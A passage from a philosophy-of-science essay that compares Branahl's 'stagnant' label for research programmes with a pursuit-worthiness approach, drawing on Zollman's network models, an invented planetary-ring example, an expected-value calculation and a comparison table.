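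Stubbornness had a similar benefit. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong initial opinions, the fully connected groups did best, because members did not give up a method too soon and eventually had enough information to agree. But when stubborn scientists also saw few results, they often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough to give each method a fair trial and then ends.

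*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the advantage of sharing fewer results depends on the numbers one puts into the model. The case for temporary diversity is stronger. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many ways of improving a group's decisions work by prolonging this diversity. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the same mechanisms do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory.

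These models give a better reason to keep a few people on some of the programmes that Branahl calls degenerating than on those he calls stagnant, because scientists can test those degenerating programmes but not the stagnant ones. Kitcher's formula assumes that extra people raise a method's chance of success, but if an outside obstacle prevents every test, a hundred people have no more chance of an empirical result than one. In Zollman's model, scientists learn about a method by trying it, and trying a blocked method teaches them nothing. Supporters of a stagnant programme could instead argue that someone may find an easier test, as Einstein did when he worked out what to measure in Brownian motion, or that the necessary skills would disappear if nobody worked on it.

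### Two descriptions of one programme

The invented programme on planetary rings has had no success in forty years, because testing its predictions requires a telescope nobody can afford. Branahl would call it stagnant. A follower of Laudan might say it has made no progress so far but is still worth pursuing.

The best argument for Branahl's word is that the second description omits the cause. That description would also fit a programme that had failed ten tests but whose theorists had just had an interesting idea. A funder should treat such a programme, which needs a better theory, differently from one that needs an instrument. A young astronomer would also want to know whether her predecessors had failed or had been unable to try. Anyone can check the claim that the telescope would need a 200-metre mirror, but philosophers disagree about what makes a programme worth pursuing, and Shaw doubts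 that anyone can tell.

A defender of the two questions can answer that adding the cause takes only a few words, as in "no progress so far, because nobody can afford the telescope". Branahl thinks the label "stagnant" should encourage researchers to carry on, but in a footnote about the Future Circular Collider he suggests that it should make funders cautious. They might "watch and wait", delaying large investments until the field shows clear signs of renewed dynamism. Both pieces of advice may be sensible, but neither follows from the label. The advice to funders could be self-defeating, because the ring programme cannot produce new results until somebody builds the telescope.

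Asking about pursuit leads to more specific advice, because one can ask it about each project. Suppose that a funder would pay 100 million dollars to learn whether the rings exist. A telescope that costs 20 billion is then out of the question. But suppose that a theorist who costs 100,000 dollars a year has a 1 per cent chance of devising a test that needs only a 10-million-dollar instrument. The expected net gain from employing the theorist for a year is

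0.01 × (100 million − 10 million) − 100,000 = 800,000 dollars

So the funder should fund the theorist and not the telescope. These figures are invented, but a real funder also has to choose between projects with very different costs, and the word "stagnant" doesn't help with that choice because it describes the whole programme.

Branahl's criterion of scientific value causes a further problem. To apply it, people must first decide whether the remaining questions deserve serious effort. That decision already settles much of whether the programme is worth pursuing, so they cannot then use the resulting label to settle it.

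The two approaches also differ on other programmes:

| Programme | Branahl's verdict | Answers to the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| The ring programme after forty years | Stagnant | No success yet; theoretical work is worth its cost, but the telescope is not |
| The ring programme after two years | Progressive, by the rule as it stands | No success yet; worth pursuing if its plan is good |
| A programme that has answered all its questions | Closed, which is outside his three categories | Successful; nothing left to pursue |
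| A programme that has failed ten tests but has a good new idea | Degenerating | No success; perhaps worth a few people's time |

The answers in the last column are more informative but easier to give insincerely. Members of a failing programme can say that it is "still worth pursuing" without naming any obstacle, whereas calling it stagnant requires them at least to say what is preventing a test.
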